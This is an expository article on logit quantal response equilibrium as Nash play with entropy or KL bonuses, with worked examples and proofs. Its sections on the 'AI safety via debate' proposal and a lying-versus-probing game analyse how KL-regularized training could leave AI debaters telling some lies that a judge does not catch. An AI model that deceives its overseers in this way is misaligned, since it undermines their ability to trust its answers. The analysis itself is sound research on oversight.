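# Logit quantal response equilibrium as Nash play with entropy-regularized payoffs

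## Nash equilibrium, noisy choice and the debate game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result also depends on what others choose. Its standard prediction, the Nash equilibrium, assumes that nobody ever picks the worse of two options. In a logit quantal response equilibrium (logit QRE), players sometimes choose worse actions, but they choose better ones more often and correctly anticipate each other's errors. The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995 and tested it on data from laboratory games. The strategies in a logit QRE are also the Nash equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which each player receives an added bonus for randomness in their own play. Developers often add a closely related term when training language models, so the result is also relevant to a proposal to have two AI systems argue against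 each other before a judge.

### A small game and its equilibrium

Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row picks Up or Down, and Column picks Left or Right. Each cell of the table shows the players' payoffs, the amounts they receive from that outcome, with Row's first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The economist Jack Ochs ran this game in 1995 with X set at 1, 4 and 9. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) use it in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* to explain what is peculiar about mixed equilibria. Row wants to land on Up-Left or Down-Right, and Column wants to avoid both.

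A pure strategy is a single action, and a mixed strategy gives each action a probability. The expected payoff of an action is its average payoff, weighted by how likely the opponent is to make each choice. If Column plays Right with probability q, Row's expected payoff is X(1 − q) from Up and q from Down. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the opponent's strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing alone. Nash set out the concept for games with any number of players in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*.

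No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because in every cell one player would gain by switching actions. Both players must therefore randomize, and a player is willing to randomize only when both actions have the same expected payoff. Row is indifferent when X(1 − q) = q, which gives q = X/(1 + X). If Row plays Up with probability p, Column earns 1 − p from Left and p from Right, and is indifferent when p = 1/2.

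The prize X affects Column's equilibrium mix but not Row's. As X rises from 1 to 4 to 9, Column's probability of Right goes from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9, while Row still plays Up with probability 0.5. If Row played Up more than half the time to go for the bigger prize, Column's best response would be to play Right every time, and Row would never win it. Row's equilibrium mix has to leave Column indifferent, and Column's payoffs have not changed. In games of this kind, a player's equilibrium mix depends on the opponent's payoffs, not the player's own.

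This gives a sharp prediction, which an experimenter can test by changing one player's prize and checking whether that player's behavior changes. Such a change is called an own-payoff effect. Turocy's (2016) tutorial *Doing statistical game theory* recomputes the X = 4 game and identifies this effect as the reason quantal response equilibrium was of interest there.

When X = 1, the two payoffs add up to 1 in every cell. The game is then equivalent to a zero-sum game, because subtracting one half from every payoff makes the totals zero without changing any best response. (With X = 4 or 9 the game is not zero-sum.) Equilibrium play in a zero-sum game guarantees each player a minimum average payoff. If Row tosses a coin, Row averages 1/2 whatever Column does. If Row instead plays Up 70% of the time, Column can play Right and hold Row's average to 0.3. Column can also toss a coin, which holds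 Row to 1/2 whatever Row does. The value of the game is the most that one player can secure and the least to which the other can hold them, which here is 1/2. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has exactly one value, and lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh (2026) state the theorem in matrix form. City, University of London's *Two player zero sum games* shows that a pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each player's strategy maximizes that player's worst-case average payoff.

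### Noisy choice

Psychologists studied error long before game theorists did. Louis Thurstone in the 1920s and Duncan Luce in the 1950s modeled experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter or which of two sounds was louder. The errors follow a pattern in which large mistakes are rare. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) recounts that people seldom err when one signal is much stronger, but that their chance of being right falls to nearly one half as the difference approaches zero.

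Under Luce's simplest rule, the probability of choosing an option equals its share of the total intensity. If expected payoffs replace intensities, options worth 1 and 3 get probabilities of 25% and 75%. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out that this rule breaks down when payoffs are negative, and that adding a constant to every payoff changes the probabilities even though it changes nothing about the choice itself. Adding 10 to both payoffs in this example changes the probabilities to 46% and 54%.

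Exponentials cure both problems. In a logit response, a player chooses action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(u(b)/τ),

where u(a) is the expected payoff of a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and τ is the temperature: the amount of noise, in the same units as the payoffs. Most experimental papers use its inverse, the precision λ = 1/τ. With two actions the formula reduces to 1/(1 + exp(−d/τ)), where d is the payoff advantage of the action in question, so only the difference matters.

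If Column tosses a coin in the game above with X = 4, Up is worth 2 to Row and Down is worth 0.5, a difference of 1.5. At a temperature τ of 0.5, Row plays Up with probability 1/(1 + e^−3), about 95%. At a temperature of 5, the probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.3), about 57%. Row's response approaches an exact best response as τ approaches zero, and uniform choice as τ grows without limit. Higher stakes also make mistakes less likely, so at a temperature of 0.5, raising X from 4 to 9 reduces the chance that Row plays Down from about 5% to 0.03%.

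In their 2005 paper, Goeree and colleagues model the noise by adding a random shock to each action's payoff and letting the player choose the action with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from the extreme-value distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly the logit ones. The shocks may be errors of perception, or they may be real differences between people in risk aversion, envy or altruism that the experimenter cannot see, in which case nobody is making a mistake.

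### Entropy and KL divergence

Another way to arrive at noisy play is to attach a price to precision, and for that one needs a measure of how random a strategy is. The usual choice is Shannon entropy. For a mixed strategy p that gives action a the probability p(a), it is

H(p) = −Σ_a p(a) log p(a).

With natural logarithms, a pure strategy has entropy 0 and a fair coin toss has entropy 0.69, the maximum for two actions. The 95–5 mix from the example has entropy 0.19. An entropy bonus adds τ·H(p) to the player's payoff, and it grows as the player's own choices become harder to predict.

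The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a strategy p has moved from some fixed strategy ρ, the reference policy:

KL(p‖ρ) = Σ_a p(a) log( p(a)/ρ(a) ).

The divergence KL(p‖ρ) is zero when the strategies p and ρ are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if p puts any probability on an action to which ρ assigns none. It depends on direction, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Moving from a 10–90 reference to a coin toss gives a divergence of 0.51, while moving from a coin-toss reference to 10–90 gives 0.37. A KL penalty, τ·KL(p‖ρ), discourages departure from the reference policy.

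If ρ is uniform over n actions, then KL(p‖ρ) = log n − H(p). Since log n doesn't depend on the strategy, penalizing divergence from uniform play is the same as rewarding entropy. A game whose payoffs include either term is called a regularized game.

### Noisy choice enters game theory

Before 1995, game theorists used small errors mostly to rule out implausible equilibria. Reinhard Selten let players tremble, or choose strategies by mistake, and studied which equilibria survive as the trembles vanish. In 1973, John Harsanyi added private random disturbances to payoffs and also let them shrink. *A bounded-rationality approach to the study of noncooperative games* (Rosenthal, 1989) keeps the noise rather than shrinking it to zero. Its solutions require only that the probability of using a strategy never falls as its expected payoff rises.

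*Entropy control costs and entropic equilibria* (Stahl, 1990) lets players influence the distribution of their own errors, at a cost proportional to the reduction in entropy, so precision is already costly in this model. But Stahl gives the errors a weight ε and takes the limit as ε goes to zero, so the entropy cost selects among Nash equilibria and does not describe visibly noisy play.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built the statistical choice model into the equilibrium. Each player responds noisily to expected payoffs that reflect the other players' noise. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is the noisy response to the others'. They proved that one always exists, showed that in the logit version the equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes, and fitted the model to several sets of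 experimental data. McKelvey and Palfrey (1996), in *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games*, showed that the model is equivalent to games in which payoffs carry random perturbations, much as in Harsanyi's model, except that the perturbations do not shrink.

The running example illustrates this feedback with X = 4 and τ = 1. If Column plays Left and Right with equal probability, Row's logit response is to play Up with probability 0.82. Column then does better with Right and plays it more often, which lowers Row's expected payoff from Up. Each player's probabilities are a logit response to the other's only when Row plays Up with probability 0.72 and Column plays Right with probability 0.61. The table compares the logit equilibrium with the Nash prediction for each of Ochs's prizes.

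| Row's prize X | Nash: Up, Right | Logit QRE at τ = 1: Up, Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.72, 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.50, 0.90 | 0.89, 0.69 |

Row's own prize now affects how Row plays. Shifting the Nash probabilities towards one half could not produce this effect, because Row's Nash probability is already one half.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI proposed a game for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. In the simplest version, two models see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Each debater's payoff is its probability of winning, so the game is zero-sum, like matching pennies, but with vastly more strategies.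 A pure strategy is a complete plan for what to write after anything the opponent might write.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to decide the last point in dispute, without considering every destination. A debater with a bad answer should eventually run out of replies.

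The formal support for this comes from complexity theory. A judge who can only check a proposed answer is limited to questions in the class NP, whose answers have proofs that are quick to verify. With optimal debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that is believed to be far larger and includes perfect play in turn-limited Go. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy because it replaces the human with a fast algorithm and gives the debaters unlimited computing power. In their one modest experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that could see nothing else. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

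For human judges, the proposal rests on a different claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. It would fail if judges believed some lie that no reply could undo. Telling that lie would then be a best response, and equilibrium play would include it. Irving and colleagues also hope that self-play training, in which a model improves by competing against copies of itself, will find an approximate equilibrium and stay near it. But debaters that have become honest may forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then lose to the next one they face.

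Training raises a further difficulty. When developers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, they commonly do not have it maximize reward alone. They take the model as it stood before this stage as the reference policy and subtract a KL penalty for moving away from it, because a model trained on reward alone can drift into text that scores well and is otherwise bad. Applied to debate, the objective for each model becomes

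(probability of winning) − τ·KL(p‖ρ).

Suppose the reference policy would produce the best honest argument once in a thousand debates. A debater that uses this argument every time incurs a penalty of at least τ·log 1000, or about 6.9τ. At τ = 0.2 that is about 1.4, which is more than the difference in payoff between certain defeat and certain victory. The hope that debate favors honesty is about the Nash equilibria of the game in which winning is the only payoff. Debaters trained with the penalty are playing a regularized game, whose equilibrium may be a different pair of strategies.

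## Why noisy best responses and an entropy bonus give the same equilibrium

The logit response can be derived in two ways that give the same choice probabilities. In one, random noise disturbs the payoffs and the player takes whichever action then looks best. In the other, there is no noise, and the player chooses a mixed strategy and receives a bonus for its entropy. A logit QRE is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game with the bonus added.

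### Noise added to payoffs

Suppose again that a player adds an independent extreme-value shock to each expected payoff u(a) and takes the action with the highest total. Under this distribution, also known as the Gumbel, a shock of scale τ is at most x with probability

exp(−exp(−x/τ)).

Let w(a) = exp(u(a)/τ), and let W be the sum of these weights over all actions. The total for action a is at most y when its shock is at most y − u(a), which has probability exp(−w(a)·e^(−y/τ)). Because the shocks are independent, the probability that every total is at most y is the product of these probabilities, which is exp(−W·e^(−y/τ)).

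Action a wins with a total near y if its own total is near y and all the others are lower. The density of that event is

(w(a)/τ)·e^(−y/τ)·exp(−W·e^(−y/τ)) = (w(a)/W) × (W/τ)·e^(−y/τ)·exp(−W·e^(−y/τ)).

Everything after the multiplication sign is the density of the highest total, so it integrates to 1. Action a therefore has the highest total with probability w(a)/W, which is the logit response.

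Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* credits Daniel McFadden and John Yellott with proving that noisy best responses generate logit choice only if the shocks have the extreme-value distribution. Normal shocks, for example, give similar but not identical probabilities.

### A bonus for entropy

Now take the noise away. The player chooses a mixed strategy p and receives p·u + τH(p), where p·u = Σ_a p(a)u(a) is the expected payoff. Let s be the logit response to u. Taking logarithms of the logit formula gives u(a) = τ log s(a) + τ log W, and substituting this into the player's objective gives

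p·u + τH(p) = τ log W + τ Σ_a p(a) log s(a) − τ Σ_a p(a) log p(a)

= τ log Σ_a exp(u(a)/τ) − τ·KL(p‖s).

The first term in the last line does not depend on p, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when p = s. The logit response is therefore the only maximizer, and the player loses τ·KL(p‖s) by choosing p instead.

In the matching pennies game with Row's prize X at 4, Up is worth 2 to Row and Down is worth 0.5 when Column tosses a coin. At τ = 1, Row's logit response is to play Up 82% of the time. This earns 1.73 on average plus an entropy bonus of 0.47, for a total of 2.20. Playing Up every time earns 2.00 and no bonus. If Row also tosses a coin, Row earns 1.25 on average plus the largest possible bonus, 0.69, for a total of 1.94.

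Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, set out both derivations and describe the entropy one as well known. The two also agree on what the choice is worth. If the shocks have mean zero, the highest noisy total averages τ log W, or 2.20 in the example, exactly the maximum of the regularized payoff. (The Gumbel distribution as written above has mean 0.577τ, which adds the same constant to every action and changes no choice.)

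The entropy bonus therefore equals the average shock on the action the player takes. Row plays Down only when Down's shock is unusually favorable compared with Up's, and Down's shock then averages 1.70. When Row plays Up, Up's shock averages 0.20. Weighting these two averages by how often Row plays each action gives the bonus, 0.47.

### The equivalence

Let Row play the mixed strategy p and Column play q, each over a finite set of actions. Write u_R(q) for the list of Row's expected payoffs against q, and u_C(p) for Column's against p. In the regularized game,

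Row receives p·u_R(q) + τH(p), and Column receives q·u_C(p) + τH(q).

**Theorem.** A pair (p, q) is a logit QRE of the original game at temperature τ if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium of the regularized game.

*Proof.* When Column's strategy q is fixed, the entries of u_R(q) are constants, and Column's bonus does not enter Row's payoff. By the identity above, Row's only best response in the regularized game is therefore the logit response to u_R(q). By the same argument, Column's only best response to p is the logit response to u_C(p). A pair (p, q) is a Nash equilibrium of the regularized game exactly when each strategy is a best response to the other. This holds exactly when each is the logit response to the other, which is the definition of a logit QRE.

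The proof also covers games that aren't zero-sum and games with more than two players. Gemp, Marris and Piliouras (2023) use the result for any number of players in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization*. Players can also have different temperatures. *An adjusted payoff-based procedure for normal form games* (2011) allows this in its version of the result, which concerns the resting points of a learning process.

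Computer scientists often define QRE by the entropy-regularized form that economists derive as a theorem. Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, define a QRE as a profile in which every player maximizes expected payoff plus an entropy bonus, and then give the logit formula. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats "entropy regularized Nash equilibria" and quantal response equilibria as two names for one concept. The equivalence also has practical uses. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, solved the regularized version of zero-sum games to infer unobserved payoffs from players' observed actions, in settings that included a small poker game.

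The entropy bonus depends on the whole mixed strategy, so in the regularized game, unlike an ordinary one, Row's payoff from a mix is not the average of Row's payoffs from Up and from Down. Checking for an equilibrium therefore means comparing a strategy with other mixes as well as with single actions. With X = 4 and τ = 1, Row plays Up with probability 0.72 in equilibrium and Column plays Right with probability 0.61. The table shows Row's payoffs from three strategies while Column's strategy stays the same.

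| Row's strategy | Average prize | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 72% of the time | 1.30 | 0.59 | 1.89 |
| Up every time | 1.56 | 0 | 1.56 |
| Up 50% of the time | 1.09 | 0.69 | 1.78 |

With the entropy bonus, Row can mix Up and Down without being indifferent between them. Here Up yields 1.56 and Down only 0.61. Instead, u(a) − τ log p(a) must be equal across actions, and it is 1.89 for both. Row plays Down less often, so a small increase in Down's probability adds more to the bonus than the same increase in Up's, which offsets Down's lower payoff. Row also strictly prefers the 72–28 mix to every alternative.

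Without the bonus, Row could gain 0.27 by always playing Up. Since p maximizes p·u + τH(p), no deviation can raise the expected payoff by more than τ times the entropy it loses. With n actions, the gain is at most τ log n, which is 0.69 in the example. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Non-Monotone Games over the Simplex* (2025) uses this bound to treat a QRE as an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game. The bound shrinks in proportion to τ, which is why logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise disappears.

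### Existence

The logit response also makes it easy to prove that an equilibrium exists. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous function that maps a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex set in finite-dimensional space into itself has at least one fixed point.

The set of all pairs of mixed strategies meets these conditions. When each player has two actions, this set is the square of points (p, q) with both probabilities between 0 and 1. The logit response function maps each pair (p, q) to Row's logit response to q and Column's logit response to p. It is continuous because it consists of exponentials divided by sums that are never zero. By Brouwer's theorem, the function leaves some pair unchanged, and that pair is a logit QRE. The regularized game therefore has a Nash equilibrium, by the theorem above. Goeree and colleagues give the same argument for a much wider range of noise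 distributions.

Exact best responses are not continuous in this way. With X = 4, Row's best response jumps from Up to Down as Column's probability of Right passes 0.8, and at 0.8 every mix is a best response. Proofs that Nash equilibria exist need an additional tool to handle such jumps.

Brouwer's theorem does not rule out multiple equilibria. Suppose two players each receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.25, this game has three logit equilibria, in which both players choose the first action 98%, 50%, or 2% of the time. Above τ = 0.5, only the 50% equilibrium remains. Two-player zero-sum games have exactly one logit QRE at every positive temperature, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) notes.

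### Two readings of the temperature

The derivations suggest different interpretations of τ. If the noise is real, τ measures how much misjudgment or private taste disturbs the player's comparison of payoffs.

If the entropy bonus is a real part of the payoff, it can reflect the disutility of choosing precisely, with no need for players to enjoy randomness. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, model a decision maker who weighs the payoff against the unpleasant effort of avoiding slips when carrying out a decision. Logit choice is a special case. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, measure the disutility of reducing mistakes by the reduction in Shannon entropy. Moving from uniform play over n actions to a strategy p reduces entropy by log n − H(p). If each unit of reduction lowers the payoff by τ, the total change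 in payoff is τH(p) − τ log n, which is the entropy bonus minus a constant.

Logit choice can also arise from the effort of learning about payoffs. In Matějka and McKay's model, a decision maker does not know the payoffs but can study them before choosing, as a firm interviews candidates before hiring one. Studying carries a penalty proportional to the expected fall in the entropy of the decision maker's beliefs. If the actions are interchangeable under the decision maker's initial beliefs, the best plan produces ordinary logit choice, with τ equal to the penalty per unit of information.

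The readings give different measures of how well a player is doing, even though the player's average winnings are the same whatever causes the noise. In the equilibrium with X = 4 and τ = 1, Row wins an average of 1.30.

| What lies behind Row's choices | Average prize | Adjustment | Row's overall payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged payoffs | 1.30 | none | 1.30 |
| Private tastes, with mean-zero shocks | 1.30 | +0.59 | 1.89 |
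| Cost of precision, starting from a coin toss | 1.30 | −0.10 | 1.20 |

They also differ on the value of having more options. If τ = 1 and each of ten actions is worth 1, a player with private tastes expects 3.30, because one of the ten will usually have a large favorable shock. A player penalized for departing from uniform play gets 1, as she would with only two such actions. Mattsson and Weibull list the absence of a penalty at uniform play among the ways their model differs from the random-utility approach.

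How often players choose each action in a single game cannot distinguish the two derivations, because both give the same function of expected payoffs. Adding or removing actions can be more informative. In the model of Matějka and McKay, a new action can make an existing one more likely because it changes which information is worth acquiring, and no random-utility model allows that. Whether τ behaves like the scale of the noise or the weight on the entropy bonus when experimenters change the conditions is an empirical question.

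Matějka and McKay criticize the noise account because nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason for shocks to have the extreme-value distribution. The objection is fair, but measuring costs by Shannon entropy is also a specific assumption. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) replaces Shannon entropy with a broader family of cost measures and obtains a broader family of choice rules that includes logit. The exact logit form therefore depends on a convenient modeling assumption in either account.

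### A reference policy other than uniform play

The entropy bonus treats uniform play as the natural starting point. A KL penalty replaces uniform play with any fixed strategy ρ, and no new proof is necessary. Writing out the divergence gives

p·u − τ·KL(p‖ρ) = Σ_a p(a)·[u(a) + τ log ρ(a)] + τH(p).

This is the entropy-bonus problem with τ log ρ(a) added to the payoff of each action. Its only maximizer is

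p(a) = ρ(a)·exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ_b ρ(b)·exp(u(b)/τ).

The theorem and the existence proof still hold with a reference policy ρ, which may differ between players. A player never chooses an action that has zero probability under their ρ, however high its payoff. The equilibrium can still be interpreted as noisy best responses, but the shock on each action a is now biased by an added τ log ρ(a).

For two actions, the formula is simplest in terms of odds:

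p(a)/p(b) = [ρ(a)/ρ(b)] × exp((u(a) − u(b))/τ).

Suppose Column tosses a coin again, so that Up beats Down by 1.5, and Row's reference policy plays Up only 10% of the time. At τ = 1 the payoff advantage multiplies the odds on Up by 4.48, but those odds start at 1 to 9, so Row plays Up 33% of the time and Down, the worse action, 67%. At τ = 0.5 the multiplier is 20, and Row plays Up 69% of the time. The worse action b remains more likely than the better action a whenever τ log(ρ(b)/ρ(a)) exceeds the payoff advantage of a, which here means at any temperature above 0.68.

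With the entropy bonus alone this can't happen, because a player then always plays better actions more often than worse ones. With a reference policy, the reversal can persist in equilibrium. If Row has the 10–90 reference policy, Column has a uniform one, and X = 4 and τ = 1 as before, then in equilibrium Row plays Up with probability 0.39 and Column plays Right with probability 0.45. Up is then worth 2.21 to Row and Down 0.45, yet Row plays Down 61% of the time. With uniform references for both players, the probabilities were 0.72 and 0.61. Column wants to avoid matching Row, so it plays Left more often when Row plays Down more often. Changing ρ can therefore change behavior considerably even when the payoffs and temperature stay the same.

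Matějka and McKay derive a similar formula that adds a weight to each action's payoff inside the exponential. The weights favor actions that looked promising before the decision maker studied them, and they affect the choice more as the cost of information rises. Unlike a reference policy, which stays fixed when τ changes, these weights come from the decision maker's optimal plan and vary with the cost of information.

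The reference can also be the player's own current strategy. In the algorithm that Cen and colleagues study, every player repeatedly updates by the rule

new(a) ∝ current(a)^(1−ητ) · exp(η·r(a)),

where r(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the others' current play and η is the step size. The updated strategy is exactly what a player would choose with an entropy bonus of weight τ and a KL penalty of weight 1/η − τ for leaving the current strategy. A smaller step size amounts to a heavier penalty on change.

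### Other noise and other penalties

Other kinds of noise correspond to other payoff terms, just as Gumbel noise corresponds to the entropy bonus. Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that if the shocks have a joint density that is positive everywhere, and the resulting choice probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, then there is a convex penalty V(p) such that the player behaves as if maximizing p·u − V(p). This holds even if the shocks are correlated.

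Let M(u) be the average of the highest noisy total. If u(a) rises by a tiny amount, the highest total rises by that amount when action a has the highest total, and otherwise stays the same. The slope of M with respect to u(a) is therefore the probability of choosing a. Define the penalty V(p) as the largest value of p·u − M(u) over all payoff lists u. Because M is convex, a standard result on convex functions implies that M(u) is also the largest value of p·u − V(p) over all strategies p. The strategy that attains this maximum is the list of slopes of M at u, which are the choice probabilities. With Gumbel noise, M(u) = τ log W, which gives V(p) = −τH(p).

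A simple case shows how the penalty changes with the noise. Suppose there are two actions, the first has a payoff advantage of d, and the difference between the shocks is uniform between −s and s. The first action then has probability 1/2 + d/(2s), a linear rule that Goeree and colleagues trace to Rosenthal. The matching penalty is s(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of the first action. (Uniform noise does not satisfy the conditions of the theorem, but this case is easy to check directly.) With the quadratic penalty, unlike with the entropy bonus, the player gives the worse action zero probability once d reaches s.

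Logit choice is known to give duplicate options too much total probability, and correlated shocks help correct this. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019), in *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, repeat the standard example of a traveler who values a red bus, a blue bus and a car equally. Logit choice gives each a probability of one third, although the color of a bus should not matter and one would expect the traveler to take the car half the time. In a nested logit model, the two buses have correlated shocks, and their combined probability approaches one half as the correlation becomes perfect. The matching penalty has separately weighted entropy terms for the choice between groups and the choice within a group. Ling and colleagues use this penalty to model players who are more careful at some stages of a game than at others. A KL penalty can give the same probabilities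 if the reference policy assigns a quarter to each bus and a half to the car, but then someone has to decide in advance which options count as duplicates.

The converse of the theorem is false. Hofbauer and Sandholm give the counterexample V(p) = −Σ_a log p(a), a penalty that John Harsanyi had studied in the 1970s. It is convex and keeps every probability above zero, so it gives a well-defined response, p(a) = 1/(c − u(a)), where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. But with four or more actions, no distribution of shocks produces that response.

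When payoffs are noisy, raising the second action's payoff takes some wins from the first action, namely those in which the second was a close runner-up. If the third action's payoff has already been raised, the third has taken some of those wins, so fewer remain. Each increase must therefore lower the first action's probability by less than it would have without the other. With the logarithmic penalty, this can fail. Suppose three actions have a payoff of 0 and a fourth has a payoff of 18.8. The first action then has a probability of 5.01%. Raising the second action's payoff to 15 lowers this to 4.95%, and then raising the third's to 15 lowers it to 4.88%, a larger drop than before. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that the failure occurs whenever three actions are all unlikely enough, which requires a fourth to take up the remaining probability.

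Penalties are therefore a broader class than noise. A game with a convex penalty on each player's own strategy still has Nash equilibria, but its players need not behave like noisy maximizers of any kind. Some modelers now start from the penalty and omit the noise, as *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium* (2026) does for route choice on road networks.

Some choice rules give each action a weight that depends only on its own payoff, and make its probability equal to its share of the total weight. Hofbauer and Sandholm show that logit is the only such rule that either noise or a penalty can generate. Under both, a small rise in b's payoff must change the probability of a by as much as the same rise in a's payoff would change the probability of b. Rules based on shares have this symmetry only if the weight grows at the same percentage rate at every payoff, which makes it an exponential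 function of the payoff. Luce's simplest rule, which uses the payoffs themselves as weights, lacks this symmetry. With options worth 1 and 3, a small rise in the better option's payoff lowers the worse one's probability by one sixteenth of the rise, while the same rise in the worse option's payoff lowers the better one's probability by three sixteenths.

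## Zero-sum games: a single equilibrium and training that converges to it

A zero-sum game has exactly one logit QRE at each positive temperature, even if it has infinitely many Nash equilibria. Simple training rules converge to that QRE, but they can cycle without the entropy bonus. Both results depend on the bonus, which gives each player a single best response to any opponent strategy.

### One function for both players

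Let M be Row's payoff matrix. When Row plays p and Column plays q, Row's expected payoff is pᵀMq and Column's is −pᵀMq. A Nash equilibrium is a saddle point of pᵀMq, a pair of strategies at which Row cannot raise this value by changing p and Column cannot lower it by changing q.

With entropy bonuses, Row receives pᵀMq + τH(p) and Column receives −pᵀMq + τH(q). These payoffs add up to τH(p) + τH(q), not zero, so the theory of zero-sum games might seem not to apply. But Column's bonus depends only on Column's own strategy. Subtracting it from Row's payoff changes how much Row receives but not which strategy is best for Row. In the same way, subtracting Row's bonus from Column's payoff has no effect on Column's choice. After both subtractions Row receives

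V(p, q) = pᵀMq + τH(p) − τH(q)

and Column receives −V(p, q). This game is zero-sum, and its best responses are those of the regularized game, whose Nash equilibria are the logit QREs. The logit QREs are therefore exactly the saddle points of V. The argument also works with different temperatures for the two players, or with a KL penalty in place of each bonus.

### Why the equilibrium is unique

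Suppose V had two saddle points, (p, q) and (p′, q′). A player who uses some other strategy in place of the logit response loses τ times the KL divergence between them, as the previous section showed. Applying this to each player at each equilibrium gives

V(p, q) − V(p′, q) = τKL(p′‖p)

V(p′, q) − V(p′, q′) = τKL(q‖q′)

V(p′, q′) − V(p, q′) = τKL(p‖p′)

V(p, q′) − V(p, q) = τKL(q′‖q).

The left sides add up to zero because every term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. No divergence is negative, so all four must be zero, and the two equilibria are the same. Ling and colleagues credit this uniqueness result to Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016).

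At zero temperature the right sides vanish for any strategies, so the argument doesn't establish whether the strategies coincide. The cancellation also requires the same function V for both players. The coordination game in the previous section has no such function, and it has three logit equilibria at low temperatures.

The logit QRE is also unique in some games with more than two players. In a network game, each player faces several neighbors and uses the same strategy against all of them. Even if all players' payoffs always add up to zero, the game can have many Nash equilibria, and a player's payoff can differ between them. But Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) proved in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* that such a game has only one logit QRE when every player's temperature is positive. Ma (2026) gives a direct proof in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy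 Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*.

### A game of lying and probing

Alice makes a statement that is either honest or a lie, and Bob decides at the same time whether to probe it. The table shows Alice's payoffs, and Bob receives the negative of each.

| | Bob probes | Bob does not probe |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice is honest** | 0 | 0 |
| **Alice lies** | −1 | +1 |

Alice can guarantee herself a payoff of 0 by always being honest. If she lies with any positive probability, Bob can make her lose on average by probing every time, so honesty is her only Nash strategy. Bob has many Nash strategies, because any probability of probing from 1/2 to 1 makes lying unprofitable, and when Alice never lies, Bob gets 0 whatever he does.

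Let x be the probability that Alice lies and y the probability that Bob probes. Lying is worth 1 − 2y to Alice, and honesty is worth 0. Probing is worth x to Bob, and not probing is worth −x, a difference of 2x. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the logit QRE solves

x = σ((1 − 2y)/τ) and y = σ(2x/τ).

In the first equation, x falls as y rises, and in the second, y rises with x, so the two curves cross only once. The last column of the table shows how often Alice would lie at the same temperature if Bob always probed.

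| τ | Alice lies | Bob probes | Alice lies if Bob always probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 69.2% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 27.1% | 74.7% | 11.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% | 66.6% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01 | 0.07% | 53.6% | practically never |

At τ = 0.1, 3.5% of Alice's statements in equilibrium are lies, more than 700 times the rate if Bob always probed. Bob gains less from probing when lies are rarer, and at this rate it improves his average payoff by only 0.07. That is less than the temperature, so he skips probing a third of the time. A lie then loses Alice a third of a point on average instead of a whole point, so she lies more often.

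Bob also has no incentive to prevent lies, because he wins only by catching them. At τ = 0.1 he averages 0.0115 per round in equilibrium, but he would average 0.000045 if he always probed and Alice adjusted.

Lowering either player's temperature makes lies rarer. Lowering only Bob's from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces lying from 3.5% to 0.6%, and lowering only Alice's reduces it to 0.5%.

### How much a player could gain by deviating

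As the previous section showed, a player who deviates from a logit QRE can raise their payoff in the original game by at most τ times the entropy lost. The entropy of a strategy p can fall by at most H(p), so the gain is at most τH(p).

This bound is tighter than the previous section's τ log n whenever the player favors some actions over others. At τ = 0.1, Alice could gain 0.0115 by always being honest, compared with an entropy bound of 0.015 and a τ log n bound of 0.069. Bob could gain 0.023 by always probing, compared with an entropy bound of 0.064.

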